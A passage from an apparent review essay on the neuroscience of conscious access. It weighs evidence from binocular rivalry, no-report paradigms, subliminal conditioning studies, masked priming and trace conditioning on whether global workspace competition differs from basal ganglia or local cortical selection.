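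The hidden stripes still reached the cortex. They produced a tilt aftereffect, in which stripes viewed afterwards seem to lean away from the angle of the earlier ones. Brain scans showed significant activity in early visual cortex and only a minimal response in parietal and frontal areas.

The team then looked for competition in three ways. They first paired a faint but visible grating in one eye with either hidden stripes or a uniform disc in the other. The hidden stripes competed more strongly with the grating than the disc did, although observers could not tell the stripes from the disc. In another experiment, a uniform field in one eye changed to hidden stripes. Observers did not notice the change, but about 200 milliseconds later it suppressed the other eye's input. Finally, the team showed hidden stripes to both eyes and briefly flashed probes to one eye at a time. Responses to the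 probes gave evidence of sustained rivalry between the two hidden patterns.

The last experiment bears most directly on access because neither rival was visible, whereas in the first, hidden stripes strengthened a contest that already had a visible competitor. However, the probes are sudden flashes in one eye, which could disturb the contest they are meant to measure. Zou and colleagues also rely on two displays looking the same, but a person can have a faint impression of a difference without being confident enough to mention it. The weak frontal response fits with the stripes being invisible but does not rule out such an impression.

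Even if the stripes were entirely invisible, the observers were awake and looking at the disc. The same group had earlier found that the brain needs focused attention to resolve conflicts of this kind. Together, the findings suggest that the visual system can work on a conflict that a person is unaware of, although the person may need to attend to the place where it occurs.

### The frontal response to a switch

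In visible rivalry, frontal and parietal areas become more active when the percept switches. Zaretskaya and Narinyan (2014), in *Introspection, attention or awareness?*, note that this activity seems common to all ambiguous stimuli, whereas the temporal areas involved depend on what the images show. A workspace theorist could take the frontal and parietal activity to mark the moment when a new content wins. Knapen, Brascamp and colleagues (2011), in *The Role of Frontal and Parietal Brain Areas in Bistable Perception*, describe brief responses in a mainly right-sided frontal and parietal network around each switch. These responses might reflect the start of the switch, or equally what people do after it, such as noticing it, judging it and pressing a button.

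In 2014, Frässle and colleagues found a way to track rivalry without button presses. They showed one eye a grating drifting left and the other a grating drifting right. Moving patterns cause optokinetic nystagmus, a reflex in which the eyes slowly follow the motion and then jump back. *The No-Report Paradigm*, a review of methods that don't rely on people's reports, explains that during rivalry the slow movement follows the direction the person currently perceives. After checking the eye movements against people's reports, the researchers could tell which grating was dominant while people only watched.

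Frässle and colleagues compared rivalry with a replay, in which the images on the screen physically changed, both with and without reports. Rivalry-related frontal activity almost disappeared during passive viewing, so they concluded that it was related to reporting or introspection and did not drive the switches in perception. *Separable pupillary signatures of perception and action during perceptual multistability* applied the same two-by-two design to pupil size and found that perceiving a change and acting on it have separate effects on the pupil.

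Passive observers can still notice that the motion has reversed, and may think about it. Brascamp, Blake and Knapen (2015), in *Negligible fronto-parietal BOLD activity accompanying unreportable switches in bistable perception*, tried to prevent this noticing too. Each eye saw different moving dots, but the two sets of dots had the same overall statistics. Perception demonstrably switched from one eye's dots to the other's, but observers could not report the switches because the two views looked alike. The frontal and parietal responses to the switches became negligible in functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen. The researchers concluded that these responses are consequences of a switch, and that selection among alternatives may happen outside the brain's executive systems, which decide between actions.

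Brascamp and colleagues provide good evidence that a perceptual contest can be settled without help from frontal and parietal cortex, but weaker evidence that it can be settled without access to the winner. Observers saw the dominant eye's dots throughout and only failed to notice when dominance switched. In the experiments with fused stripes, by contrast, the orientation of the stripes never became accessible. A workspace could also have treated two fields of similar dots as the same content, in which case a switch between them would not have changed what it contained.

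The small frontal response is also hard to interpret because brain scans measure an area's total activity. *Bistable Percepts in the Brain* points out that this total may stay constant during rivalry if two equally strong populations in the area take turns. That argument applies to the frontal cortex as much as to V1, so scans could miss competition between intermingled groups of frontal cells, provided the competition caused no burst of extra activity at the moment of the switch.

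### Prefrontal signals without a report

Some later experiments without report have found traces of the percept in places where brain scans had suggested little activity. *Decoding internally generated transitions of conscious contents in the prefrontal cortex* (2022) showed monkeys drifting gratings. On some trials the two eyes' gratings were in rivalry, and on others the display itself alternated between them. The researchers could decode changes of percept from prefrontal activity although the animals gave no reports. *Feedback information transfer in the human brain reflects bistable perception* (Canales-Johnson, Beerendonk and colleagues, 2023) used scalp recordings of electrical activity in people, and also found that information transfer along feedback routes reflects perception without a report.

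These results are compatible with those of Brascamp and colleagues, because the prefrontal cortex can represent the current percept without having caused the switch to it. The researchers who worked with monkeys say that activating the relevant cells directly would help to establish their causal role. Their gratings also differed visibly, so each switch changed what a monkey could see, unlike switches between the matched dots. If a workspace receives the result of a competition that takes place elsewhere, one would expect it to contain a population that represents the winner.

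The suppressed image may also remain represented in high-level visual cortex. *A new no-report paradigm reveals that face cells encode both consciously perceived and suppressed stimuli* examined face-responsive cells during rivalry without report and found that they carried information about both the visible image and the suppressed one. The earlier finding that almost all neurons in the inferior temporal cortex follow the percept had suggested that the competition is over by that stage. If the suppressed image is still represented there, activity in high-level visual cortex is not enough to make a content accessible.

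*Beyond Cortical Signatures* identifies a problem with all of these methods. Without a report, researchers do not know what the participant experienced. Eye movements are a good substitute only if they still follow the percept when nobody asks about it, and researchers can check that link only when people report. The review also warns that a missing frontal response does not refute theories that give the prefrontal cortex a central role in consciousness.

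### Alternation under anaesthesia

Anaesthesia removes awareness as well as report. Xu, Han and colleagues (2016), in *Rivalry-Like Neural Activity in Primary Visual Cortex in Anesthetized Monkeys*, showed conflicting images to the two eyes of monkeys under general anaesthesia and studied the activity in V1. Parts of V1 contain ocular dominance columns, patches of cells that respond mainly to one eye. They recorded left-eye and right-eye columns at once with intrinsic signal optical imaging, which detects small changes in the light that active tissue reflects. They analysed single trials because averaging across trials would blur switches that happen at different times.

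Activity alternated between the left-eye and right-eye columns, rising in one set as it fell in the other, although the images did not change. Features of the stimulus affected this alternation much as they affect rivalry in conscious observers.

This goes further than the surround suppression and flash suppression that also survive anaesthesia, because a change to the stimulus triggers those, whereas here dominance alternated by itself. It also addresses the worry that feedback drives the changes in V1 during ordinary rivalry. Bahmani and colleagues note that the connections returning to V1 from later visual areas are at least as dense as those bringing signals in. In an awake animal, the changes in V1 could therefore reflect a decision made elsewhere or attention to the winning image. Both explanations are much less plausible under general anaesthesia.

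The optical signal pools the activity of many cells, so alternating columns show that each eye's input was stronger in turn, but not that the cells on the weaker side stopped firing. An anaesthetised monkey also has no percept to compare with the signal, so Xu and colleagues could identify the alternation as rivalry only by its resemblance to what happens in awake observers.

### One contest or several

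It is still unsettled whether the competition between unseen images is the same one that decides what people see. The hidden stripes suppressed the other eye's input and strengthened a visible rivalry, which suggests that the two are related. But *Does V1 response suppression initiate binocular rivalry?* (2023) gives a reason for doubt. It reports recordings from V1 in primates that viewed a grating with one eye before a conflicting grating appeared in the other. If general suppression in V1 started rivalry, the cells should have become less active when the conflict began, but they briefly responded more strongly. The researchers propose that adaptation to the first grating may start rivalry instead.

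The other difficulty is that if rivalry requires focused attention, as He's group found in awake people, anaesthetised monkeys should not show it. Perhaps the columns in V1 can alternate without attention, while rivalry as people experience it depends on further stages that do need it. This fits the hybrid model of Randolph Blake and Nikos Logothetis, which Bahmani and colleagues describe, in which competition occurs at several levels of the visual system. If this explanation is correct, the alternation in V1 is a good contrast case, but ordinary visible rivalry is not, because it combines that alternation with later processing that may include entry to the workspace.

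## Selecting and learning actions without awareness

Rats without a cortex can still select actions, but they can't report what they are conscious of. Experiments with people can test whether selection by the basal ganglia requires the person to be conscious of the signals that guide a choice. Researchers usually flash a cue between two patterned images, called masks, so briefly that people report not seeing it, then look for its effect on what they do. Only the cue is invisible. People know which response they made, and in the learning experiments they usually see what they win or lose.

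### Learning from cues that people do not see

Pessiglione, Petrovic and colleagues (2008), in *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*, had 20 people gamble on abstract symbols that appeared between masks for 33 or 50 milliseconds. In each of three sessions, a risky response won £1 after one symbol, lost £1 after another and had no effect after a third. The safe response never won or lost anything. The risky response was pressing a button for half of the participants and not pressing it for the other half, so that a general preference for pressing would not be mistaken for learning. The researchers told participants to follow their intuition.

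Participants won £7.50 on average, where random choices would have earned nothing, and finished with about 63 per cent of their responses correct. Afterwards the researchers showed them the symbols without masks. Participants liked the winning symbols better than the losing ones, although none recalled seeing any of them before. In a separate test, participants judged whether two masked symbols looked the same or different, and got 48 per cent right.

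To find out whether the brain was learning from prediction errors, the researchers fitted a simple model to the choices. It gives each symbol a value *Q*, which starts at 0.1. After each risky response, the value moves a tenth of the way towards the outcome, which counts as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The probability of taking the risk is

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*Q*/0.9))

In the fitted model, one win raises the value *Q* of the winning symbol from 0.1 to 0.19, and ten wins raise it to 0.69. Over those ten wins, the probability of gambling on the symbol rises from 53 per cent to 68 per cent. It can never exceed 75 per cent, because *Q* cannot exceed 1. The bias is therefore weak and builds up slowly. Pessiglione and colleagues point out that with visible symbols, people would have learned the best responses within a trial or two.

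Brain scans linked this bias to the basal ganglia. In the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, activity followed the value of the symbol when it appeared and the prediction error when the outcome appeared. The response to winning symbols grew between the first and second halves of a session, the response to losing symbols shrank, and the prediction errors became smaller, as the model implies. Activity in some visual areas beyond V1 also came to differ between winning and losing symbols, but it did not reflect prediction errors.

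If this result is right, information about a symbol can reach the striatum, acquire a value there and influence a choice without becoming available for report. That would be strong evidence that the basal ganglia can select without conscious access. But this conclusion depends on the symbols having been invisible, and the visibility test was less sensitive than the learning test, with 120 trials compared with 360 gambles. A person has to score about 59 per cent on the visibility test before the result differs reliably from guessing, so someone who could tell the symbols apart 55 per cent of the time would usually be classed as unaware. The group average of 48 per cent makes it unlikely that most participants had such an ability, though a few may have.

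Even slight visibility of the symbols could affect how much people won. The researchers excluded two more people who could describe parts of the symbols, and both had won unusually large amounts. Among the remaining 20, the correlation between visibility test scores and winnings was 0.26. This was not statistically significant, but with only 20 people a correlation has to reach about 0.44 to be significant.

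### The effect under stricter checks

Reber, Samimizad and Mormann (2018), in *Cue discriminability predicts instrumental conditioning*, varied visibility instead of trying to eliminate it, by adding random noise to pictures of objects such as a briefcase. They first found the noise level at which each of 29 participants reported recognising a picture half the time. Participants then played the gambling game with clear pictures and with pictures at one, one and a half, and two times that noise level. Later they had to identify the pictures at the same noise levels.

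The results use a measure called d′, which compares how often people give a response when it is right with how often they give it when it is wrong. Someone who cannot tell two cues apart has a d′ of zero. Someone who gambles on 93 per cent of winning cues and 7 per cent of losing ones has a d′ of about 2.9.

| Noise in the picture | Identification (d′) | Gambled on winning cue | Gambled on losing cue |
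|---|---|---|---|
| At threshold | 2.51 | 87% | 27% |
| 1.5 times threshold | 1.19 | 67% | 36% |
| 2 times threshold | 0.56 | 50% | 41% |

The difference between winning and losing cues shrank as visibility fell, and at the highest noise level it was no longer significant. The researchers also fitted a line relating learning to identification for each person. If people can learn without awareness, the line should show learning above zero where identification is zero. On average, learning at that point was estimated at −0.09, which did not differ reliably from zero. Most people could still identify some pictures at the highest noise level, so this estimate is partly an extrapolation. But the method uses everyone's data, which avoids having to decide who counts as unaware.

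Lina Skora, Ryan Scott and their colleagues have tested the effect most often. *Evidence that instrumental conditioning requires conscious awareness in humans* (Skora, Yeomans and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments, and in both the evidence favoured the absence of learning. The first used masks to hide the cue. The delay between the cue and its outcome might explain that failure, because the trace of a masked cue may have faded by the time the dopamine signal arrives. The second experiment therefore used continuous flash suppression, in which changing patterns shown to one eye keep people from seeing an image in the other, so that the cue, the action and the reward could overlap in time. It also replaced money with a reward that people enjoy without having to learn its value.

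The heart normally slows more after bad feedback than after good feedback, and it can do so before people have worked out the rules of a task. In *Awareness is required for autonomic performance monitoring in instrumental learning*, Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2022) looked for this sign of learning by recording heartbeats while people played a version of the game with two masked symbols. After every trial, participants judged whether the symbol was symmetrical and said whether they had any confidence in the judgement, even a hunch. The researchers treated trials that were both correct and confident as aware and removed them from the main analysis, along with all the data from nine people who had too many such trials.

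The remaining 27 people had a d′ of 0.07 for learning. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit learning with how well they fit no learning, was 0.27. By convention, a value below one third counts as evidence for no effect. On trials where people were aware of the symbol, the interval between heartbeats just after the feedback was about 23 milliseconds longer for losses than for wins. On unaware trials the difference was less than 1 millisecond. The hearts of unaware participants slowed before and during feedback as usual, but equally for wins and losses, as one would expect if they could not predict the outcome.

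The evidence for learning on the aware trials was also inconclusive, with a Bayes factor of 0.95. Some people had only a handful of aware trials, which is probably too few to learn from. The heartbeat result shows that people processed the feedback differently when they saw the symbol, but the experiment did not show that they could learn the game even then.

Skora, Scott and Jocham (2024), in *Stimulus awareness is necessary for both instrumental learning and instrumental responding*, tested whether people need to see a symbol to learn its value and to act on what they have learned. They recruited 38 people, and each learned one pair of visible symbols and one pair of masked symbols. After exclusions, the average d′ was 2.90 for visible symbols and 0.03 for masked ones. The researchers then masked the symbols that participants had learned while they were visible. Participants now responded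 at chance, with a d′ of −0.26 and a Bayes factor of 0.08 in favour of no effect, so knowing that a symbol meant money did not help them when they could not see it.

Seventy learning trials may have been too few to make a response automatic. Höhmann, Jocham and Skora (2025), in *Habitual control of instrumental behaviour requires conscious stimulus perception*, gave people 400 trials to practise taking or passing four symbols that stood for brands of ice cream. They then changed which ice creams were valuable, so the practised response became wrong for some symbols. When participants could see the symbols, they made more mistakes where the new rule conflicted with the habit. When masks hid the symbols, the 75 people in the analysis performed at chance and showed no bias towards their habits. Researchers often attribute habits to the basal ganglia, so a habit is the kind of response one would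 most expect an unseen cue to trigger.

A direct replication of the original effect also failed. Skora, Livermore and colleagues (2023) registered a plan in *Feasibility of unconscious instrumental conditioning* to follow the 2008 design and add a Bayesian analysis. FORRT's atlas of replications lists the outcome as failed in its entry *Subliminal Instrumental Conditioning Demonstrated in the Human Brain*.

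Some later results are positive. *Attention is necessary for subliminal instrumental conditioning* (Mastropasqua and Turatto, 2015) reports learning from unseen cues in two experiments, but only when people attended to the place where the cue appeared. Reber and colleagues also cite a 2013 study by Atas and others that found learning from symbols made unrecognisable by surrounding clutter. Skora and her colleagues reply that clutter may leave more of the stimulus accessible than masks do, and that the study did not check awareness on every trial.

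The stricter checks may hide an effect. Removing every trial on which a person judged the symbol correctly and with some confidence also removes trials with the strongest signal, where unconscious learning would be easiest to find. This explanation is less convincing because Reber's team removed no trials and still found no effect. *The value of consciousness*, a 2025 paper, says that experiments by Skora and colleagues showed "rather decisively" that human learning of this type requires awareness. That is a little too strong, since much of the evidence comes from one group of collaborators using similar symbols, but it is more reasonable than continuing to cite the 2008 result as proof of unconscious learning.

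These failures concern behaviour. The 2008 scans raised a separate question, whether the striatum could register the value of an unseen symbol without passing it on to the circuits that control choice. Skora, Scott and Jocham think this unlikely, because a registered value should at least have made people approach a good symbol faster or changed their heartbeat, although their own reaction-time data were inconclusive. They suggest using brain imaging to find where the process fails.

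### Unseen arrows and stop signals

Masked stimuli have a much more reliable effect when they call for a response that people are already prepared to make. In 1998 Martin Eimer and Friederike Schlaghecken asked people to press a left or right button as fast as possible in response to an arrow. Shortly before each arrow, a masked arrow pointed in the same or the opposite direction. *Evidence for a Role of a Cortico-Subcortical Network* (2012) reports that people respond faster to matching arrows when the second arrow follows the mask within about 80 milliseconds, but slower when the gap is roughly 80 to 200 milliseconds.

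The usual explanation is that the unseen arrow begins to activate a response, which the motor system then suppresses. If the visible arrow calls for the same response during this period, the person has to overcome the suppression. *Brain mechanisms underlying automatic and unconscious control of motor action* (2012), a review, reports that electrical recordings over the motor cortex in the 1998 experiment showed an initial activation of the primed response before the reversal, which supports this order of events.

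In *Human Medial Frontal Cortex Mediates Unconscious Inhibition of Voluntary Action*, researchers flashed the hidden arrow for 20 milliseconds, then masked it with random lines for 100 milliseconds. No participant could identify its direction better than chance, and the average score was 52 per cent. Every control participant responded more slowly when the hidden arrow matched the visible one, by 9 to 43 milliseconds (22 on average).

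Researchers disagree about what causes the slowing. Sumner (2008), in *Negative and positive masked-priming*, separates several questions that the original theory had treated as one, including whether the slowing comes from motor inhibition at all or from an interaction between the images. For example, a mask that contains parts of both arrows could itself prime the opposite response. The random lines in the medial frontal experiment guard against this objection. Schlaghecken, Rowley and colleagues (2008), in *The negative compatibility effect*, found the slowing under a wider range of conditions than critics had expected, which supports a general process of motor control. Ocampo and Finkbeiner (2013), in *The negative compatibility effect with relevant masks*, tracked people's hands as they reached for a target, to test whether the hidden arrow held back its own response or activated the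 opposite one. They concluded that the cause was automatic motor inhibition.

In 2003, Adam Aron and colleagues used brain scans to link this inhibition to the thalamus and the caudate nucleus, which is part of the striatum in the basal ganglia. The inhibition was also weaker in people with Huntington's disease, which damages the striatum early. *Impaired automatic but intact volitional inhibition in primary tic disorders* (2020) reports that people with tics had impaired automatic inhibition, measured with masked arrows, but could still hold back a response deliberately. Medial frontal cortex also seems to matter, so the basal ganglia are probably one part of the circuit that suppresses the response to the unseen arrow.

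Unseen signals can also stop an action. In experiments by Simon van Gaal and colleagues, people had to respond quickly unless a signal to withhold the response appeared, and on some trials a mask hid that signal. According to Skora, Scott and Jocham, hidden signals slowed responses, sometimes prevented them, and activated prefrontal regions involved in inhibitory control. The 2010 study in this series traced the hidden signals to these regions with brain scans. Like the frontal eye field responses to stimuli that monkeys did not report, this result counts against using prefrontal activity alone as a mark of access. It is less of a problem for the neuronal workspace theory, which requires ignition.

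Hidden arrows and stop signals influence behaviour, but hidden symbols that people have learned to associate with money do not. Skora, Scott and Jocham suggest two reasons. Van Gaal's hidden signals were mixed with visible ones, which kept the rule active in people's minds, whereas the test phase in Skora and colleagues' study contained only masked symbols. Stopping a response already under way may also be easier to trigger than a fresh choice between approach and avoidance. Yu-Chin Chiu and Aron found in 2014 that unseen stop signals work only when people are prepared to stop. The arrows fit this pattern too, because participants consciously adopt the rule "left arrow, left button" and use it on every trial. Unseen stimuli can apparently trigger a rule that is already active, but people have not reliably learned new rules from them.

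### Patients who wait to be asked

Damage to the basal ganglia can leave people able to act when prompted but unlikely to act on their own. Dominique Laplane and Bruno Dubois described this syndrome, called auto-activation deficit, which typically follows damage to the striatum or the globus pallidus on both sides of the brain. Patients may sit or lie for hours without doing anything or complaining of boredom. Yet they answer questions sensibly and can often carry out tasks well when asked. Some say that their mind is empty when they are alone.

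These patients can report contents and reason about them, so conscious access survives severe damage to structures that help to select actions. They move when asked, so their trouble is not simply with movement. They have lost the ability to start actions without a prompt from another person, and the loss seems to affect thoughts as well.

The syndrome is a mixed result for global workspace theory, because it can spare some of the abilities that the theory assigns to the workspace while impairing another. Patients may still be able to hold information and combine it in new ways when someone prompts them, but they fail to start intentional acts spontaneously. One interpretation is that the workspace is intact but the basal ganglia no longer help internally generated contents to enter it. The simulated networks of Dehaene and Changeux ignite spontaneously without input, and a patient with an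 empty mind might lack something comparable. This is speculative, because the evidence comes from small numbers of patients with varied damage, a lesion in the pallidum can disturb the frontal areas connected to it, and a report of an empty mind is hard to check. Someone who had many fleeting thoughts and remembered none of them might report the same thing.

### Striatal and thalamic activity when people see

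Heleen Slagter and colleagues tested in 2017 whether the basal ganglia influence what people consciously see or only receive the result. They used the attentional blink, in which noticing one target can make people miss the next, and recorded from the ventral striatum of patients who had electrodes implanted there for treatment. Activity after the first target already differed between trials where patients went on to see the second target and trials where they missed it. Slow rhythmic activity later rose only for targets that patients saw.

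The later signal could be an effect of seeing the second target that reaches the striatum from the cortex. The early difference is harder to explain this way, because it arose before the second target was either seen or missed. It may mean that the striatum helps to determine how strongly the first target holds attention, and therefore how long processing of the second is delayed. But it could also reflect an earlier event in the cortex that causes both the striatal activity and the blink. The recordings come from a few patients with a disorder serious enough to require electrodes, and nobody stimulated the striatum to test whether the patients would then see more targets.

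Recordings from the thalamus support the same conclusion. In 2025, Zepeng Fang and colleagues reported on patients with electrodes in the thalamus and prefrontal cortex, who looked for stimuli so faint that they saw them only some of the time. Activity that distinguished seen from unseen stimuli appeared earlier and more strongly in the intralaminar and medial nuclei of the thalamus than in the prefrontal cortex. The intralaminar nuclei receive signals from the basal ganglia and send signals to the striatum, so they could link selection with conscious access. However, the thalamus is not part of the basal ganglia and has many other inputs, so its early activity could come from the midbrain or the cortex.

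### How far selection and access come apart

The masked-arrow experiments provide the most secure evidence that selection can occur without conscious access. They show that circuits including the basal ganglia can activate and suppress a prepared response to a stimulus that people cannot identify. The evidence that people can learn which action to take from unseen cues has not held up well enough to rely on, although it once looked like a stronger case.

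That failure does not show that selection in the basal ganglia is a form of workspace competition. If people can learn the value of a symbol only when they see it, the workspace may simply supply the striatum with information it needs, as it does for the audience in Baars's theatre. If the striatum influences which target people see, it might be adjusting the workspace from outside, like the proposed gate for working memory.

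The human experiments have not yet shown the basal ganglia settling a competition between two unseen candidates. In the masked-arrow task the hidden stimulus suggests one response, and in the gambling game people choose whether to act on a single hidden symbol. A direct test would hide two cues that favour different actions, record from the striatum while they compete, and check awareness on every trial. For now, the evidence that the basal ganglia can settle a competition without awareness of the competitors is stronger in animals without a cortex than in people.

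## Which features separate workspace competition from other selection

Eleven features could plausibly distinguish workspace competition from other kinds of selection. To be useful, a feature must be present in the workspace and absent from the basal ganglia, local inhibition in the cortex, or both.

| Feature | Excludes the basal ganglia? | Excludes local inhibition? | Keeps the workspace? |
|---|---|---|---|
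| Inhibitory mechanism | No | No | Yes |
| Central position | No | Yes | Doubtful |
| Single winner | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| All-or-none outcome | No | Sometimes | Mostly |
| Limited capacity | No | No | Yes |
| Reach of the winner | Output yes, dopamine no | Yes | Yes |
| Content sent, not only a release signal | Yes | No | Yes |
| Openness to any kind of content | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Holding a content across a delay | Unclear | Not always | Yes |
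| Dependence on what the workspace holds | No | No | Yes |
| Reportability | Yes | Yes | Yes, perhaps by definition |

Features that describe how a competition is settled mostly fail to distinguish workspace competition from selection by the basal ganglia or cortical lateral inhibition. Features that describe what happens to the winner do better, but only reportability completely excludes both of these other kinds of selection, and there is a reason to distrust it.

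### How the competition is settled

Inhibition doesn't distinguish workspace competition from other selection, because all three systems use it. The form of inhibition doesn't distinguish it either. The basal ganglia release an action by disinhibition, but VIP interneurons also disinhibit pyramidal cells in the cortex, and Hartline and Ratliff found disinhibition in the eye of the horseshoe crab.

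Requiring a selector to be central rules out local inhibition but not the basal ganglia. Redgrave and colleagues favour the basal ganglia as a selector because a central switch needs fewer connections between distant competitors. The workspace fits this criterion less well than the basal ganglia do, since its neurons are scattered across the brain. Shanahan (2006), in *A cognitive architecture that combines internal simulation with a global workspace*, compares the workspace to the infrastructure of a communications network and does not expect to find it in any one region.

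The basal ganglia also favour a single winner among conflicting actions, although a person can walk and talk at once. Normalization in the cortex usually leaves several cells active, but the disinhibition circuit of Shen and colleagues can switch to a single winner, and in anaesthetised monkeys one eye's columns dominate V1 at a time. It is uncertain how many winners the workspace allows. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a bottleneck that limits attention to one representation at a time, but they also cite the usual estimate that human working memory holds three or four items. The number depends partly on whether, for example, a face and its name count as one content or two.

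An all-or-none outcome is typical of the workspace, but local circuits can also produce one, and the basal ganglia come close when one action has a clear lead. Dehaene and colleagues hold that a content should be either present in the workspace or absent, though its intensity can vary. If so, access should always come with ignition, but the Cogitate experiment did not find the prefrontal ignition that the theory's proponents had predicted when a picture disappeared. A strict all-or-none criterion might therefore exclude some contents that people do access.

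Limited capacity does not by itself distinguish the workspace, which is often described as a bottleneck, from other kinds of selection. Muscles limit which actions the basal ganglia can select together, and normalization caps the total response of a group of cells. These limits differ in which contents have to share them. Surround suppression acts between cells that respond to nearby parts of the same scene. In the basal ganglia, a reach and a glance can go ahead together if they use different muscles. In the experiment by Marti and colleagues, however, judging a tone could make people miss a letter, although sounds and letters do not share early sensory circuits.

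Interference between unrelated contents is therefore a better criterion than limited capacity in general. The interference could still come from a bottleneck in choosing responses, which might involve the basal ganglia, because the participants had to judge the tone. Nieuwenstein and colleagues removed the response to the first target and still found an attentional blink, but both of their targets were visual. The most informative experiment would test whether a sound that needs no response can make people miss a picture.

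### What happens to the winner

Requiring the winner to reach widely rules out local inhibition, whose effects stay mostly within a small area of cortex. It also rules out basal ganglia output, which goes to particular targets in the thalamus and brainstem. But dopamine reaches the whole striatum and much else, so reach is a good criterion only if the recipients must also get the content itself.

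Broadcasting a content can give each recipient more information than sending a release signal. Suppose that a hundred contents are equally likely to win. Identifying the winner then takes log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. If the winner is broadcast, every recipient can obtain all 6.6 bits. If a selector instead releases one of a hundred channels, each recipient gets only "go" or "no go" on its own channel. Each channel opens once in a hundred times, so this signal carries an average of about 0.08 bits.

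Shanahan measured broadcast in a similar way. His simulated workspace sent patterns to three areas of association cortex, and he calculated the mutual information between the workspace and each area, which is how much the pattern in one reveals about the pattern in the other. Mutual information rose when an area settled into a pattern like the one in the workspace. An area with no stored pattern close enough to the broadcast fell silent, so mutual information did not peak in all three areas at once. Because some recipients make no use of a given content even in a system built to broadcast, a reasonable test would require that many processes can obtain the content, but not that all of them respond.

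Local competition can also send content. A V1 cell that wins against its neighbours sends them only suppression, but it passes information about an edge or a stripe to the next visual area. A test for workspace competition therefore has to require both content and wide reach, because local competition in V1 has little reach and dopamine, which reaches widely, carries little content.

The workspace differs clearly from V1 because it can hold any kind of content, such as a word, a smell or a plan, while V1 handles a narrow range of visual features. The basal ganglia are harder to classify because they receive many kinds of signal, but each output channel serves a fixed target. The workspace is open in both input and output, since the same processes can read any kind of content it holds.

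Dependence on what the workspace already holds is one of the four conditions for a workspace, but it doesn't rule out selection by the basal ganglia or by lateral inhibition in the cortex. A person's current goal biases the competition between objects in the visual cortex and affects the salience of actions, so both kinds of selection depend on the workspace from outside. Neither, on its own, produces a chain in which the winner of one competition starts the next one in a different process. Chains like the search for the lost keys are central to the theory, but few of the experiments on attention and masking test them, since most present only one or two stimuli.

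### Trace conditioning

Workspace theorists have long claimed that holding a content across a delay requires consciousness. The best-known test is a form of classical conditioning in which a person typically hears a tone and then feels a puff of air on the eye, and after enough pairings blinks at the tone alone. In delay conditioning, the tone is still playing when the puff arrives. In trace conditioning, a silent gap separates the tone from the puff, so the brain has to keep some trace of the tone until the puff.

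*Information generation as a functional basis of consciousness* explains why the gap between two events might matter. The brain cannot have a ready-made circuit for every pair of events at every possible interval, so to link a sound with something that happens later, it has to select that sound from everything else going on and maintain information about it. This resembles selecting a content for the workspace.

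In 1998, Robert Clark and Larry Squire tested this with two sounds, only one of which predicted the puff. People learned delay conditioning whether or not they noticed which sound came before the puff, but only those who noticed learned trace conditioning. Clark and Squire also tested four patients with amnesia. *A neural model of normal and abnormal learning and memory consolidation* reports that these patients, who had hippocampal damage, learned delay conditioning at a normal rate but did not learn trace conditioning. Clark and Squire took these results to mean that trace conditioning requires "the acquisition and retention of conscious knowledge".

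Clark and Squire then tried to control awareness directly in four groups, described in *Human Eyeblink Classical Conditioning*. Two groups did a demanding second task during trace or delay conditioning, which kept them from noticing how the sounds and puffs were related. The other two were told the relationship before trace conditioning, and one of these also did the second task. Clark and Squire concluded that awareness of the relationship is critical for trace conditioning but not for delay conditioning. However, a demanding second task also takes up working memory, so it could prevent trace conditioning by disrupting storage of the tone, whether or not awareness has any effect of its own.

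A more basic difficulty in applying these results to the workspace is that everyone in the experiments could hear the tone. People differed in whether they knew that it predicted the puff. The results therefore concern awareness of a relationship between two events, and do not directly test whether the brain can hold a stimulus that a person has not consciously perceived. A direct test would mask the first stimulus. *Fishnition* reports that trace conditioning has succeeded with masked stimuli, and also in patients in a vegetative state, who show no sign of awareness. If those results are sound, they are more direct evidence against the criterion than the original experiments are for it.

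The evidence from trace conditioning is also mixed. *Pain anticipation is a new behavioural sign of minimally conscious state* argues that trace conditioning needs a workspace-like network of frontal, parietal and cingulate areas together with the medial temporal lobe. It cites a rodent study in which trace fear conditioning activated the anterior cingulate cortex and delay conditioning did not. This fits the theory of Dehaene and Changeux (2011), in which the long-range neurons of the workspace are dense in cingulate cortex. But the pain anticipation paper also notes reports of trace conditioning during sleep and under anaesthesia. Honeybees and fruit flies can learn it too. Some researchers have concluded from this that insects are conscious, while *Fishnition* describes it as counterintuitive that learning such a simple association should be enough.

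A defender can reply that some patients diagnosed as vegetative have residual consciousness that bedside examination misses. This is plausible, since Tristan Bekinschtein and colleagues found that the amount of trace conditioning in patients with disorders of consciousness was a good indicator of whether they would recover. But the reply does not explain learning under anaesthesia.

Researchers also disagree about whether only trace conditioning requires awareness. *In the Blink of an Eye* reports that Peter Lovibond and David Shanks reject the claim that people learn delay conditioning without awareness. *Conditioning, awareness, and the hippocampus* raises further problems with the 1998 study, including how hard it is to assess subjective awareness and to show that awareness is necessary or sufficient for learning.

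Even in workspace models, a system can hold a content that is not conscious. Baars and Franklin (2003) explain that the working memory module in IDA, Franklin's software agent, represents only preconscious buffers, which hold information that could become conscious but has not yet done so. A local cortical circuit with enough self-excitation can also keep a signal active after its input has ended. Success at trace conditioning is therefore weak evidence of workspace access, and it is unclear whether failure rules access out. We also learn little about the basal ganglia from these experiments, because *In the Blink of an Eye* places the association formed in delay eyeblink conditioning in the cerebellum.

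### Does reportability assume the answer?

People can report what is in the workspace, but not the release signals of the basal ganglia or the inhibition between cells in V1. Reportability therefore appears to separate workspace competition from these other kinds of selection, but researchers also use reports to decide which contents were conscious. If they sort trials by what people report, find widespread brain activity on the reported trials, and then offer reportability as the mark of the workspace, they may only be restating how they sorted the trials.

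Part of this objection does not apply to conscious access, because access includes availability for report. A report is therefore direct evidence of one kind of availability, but it cannot show that the same content is available for reasoning and flexible control, which access also includes. A failure to report likewise cannot show that a content is unavailable to processes other than speech.

In split-brain patients, surgeons have cut the connections between the two halves of the cortex to stop severe epileptic seizures from spreading. *The Allocation of Attention to Learning of Goal-Directed Actions* (Franz, 2012) describes early experiments by Michael Gazzaniga and colleagues in which one such patient received light taps on both sides of the body at once. The patient could locate the tap on the left side with the left hand, but could not describe it in words. The right half of the brain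 had processed the touch, while speech depended on the left half. Franz takes the hand's response as a sign of conscious experience.

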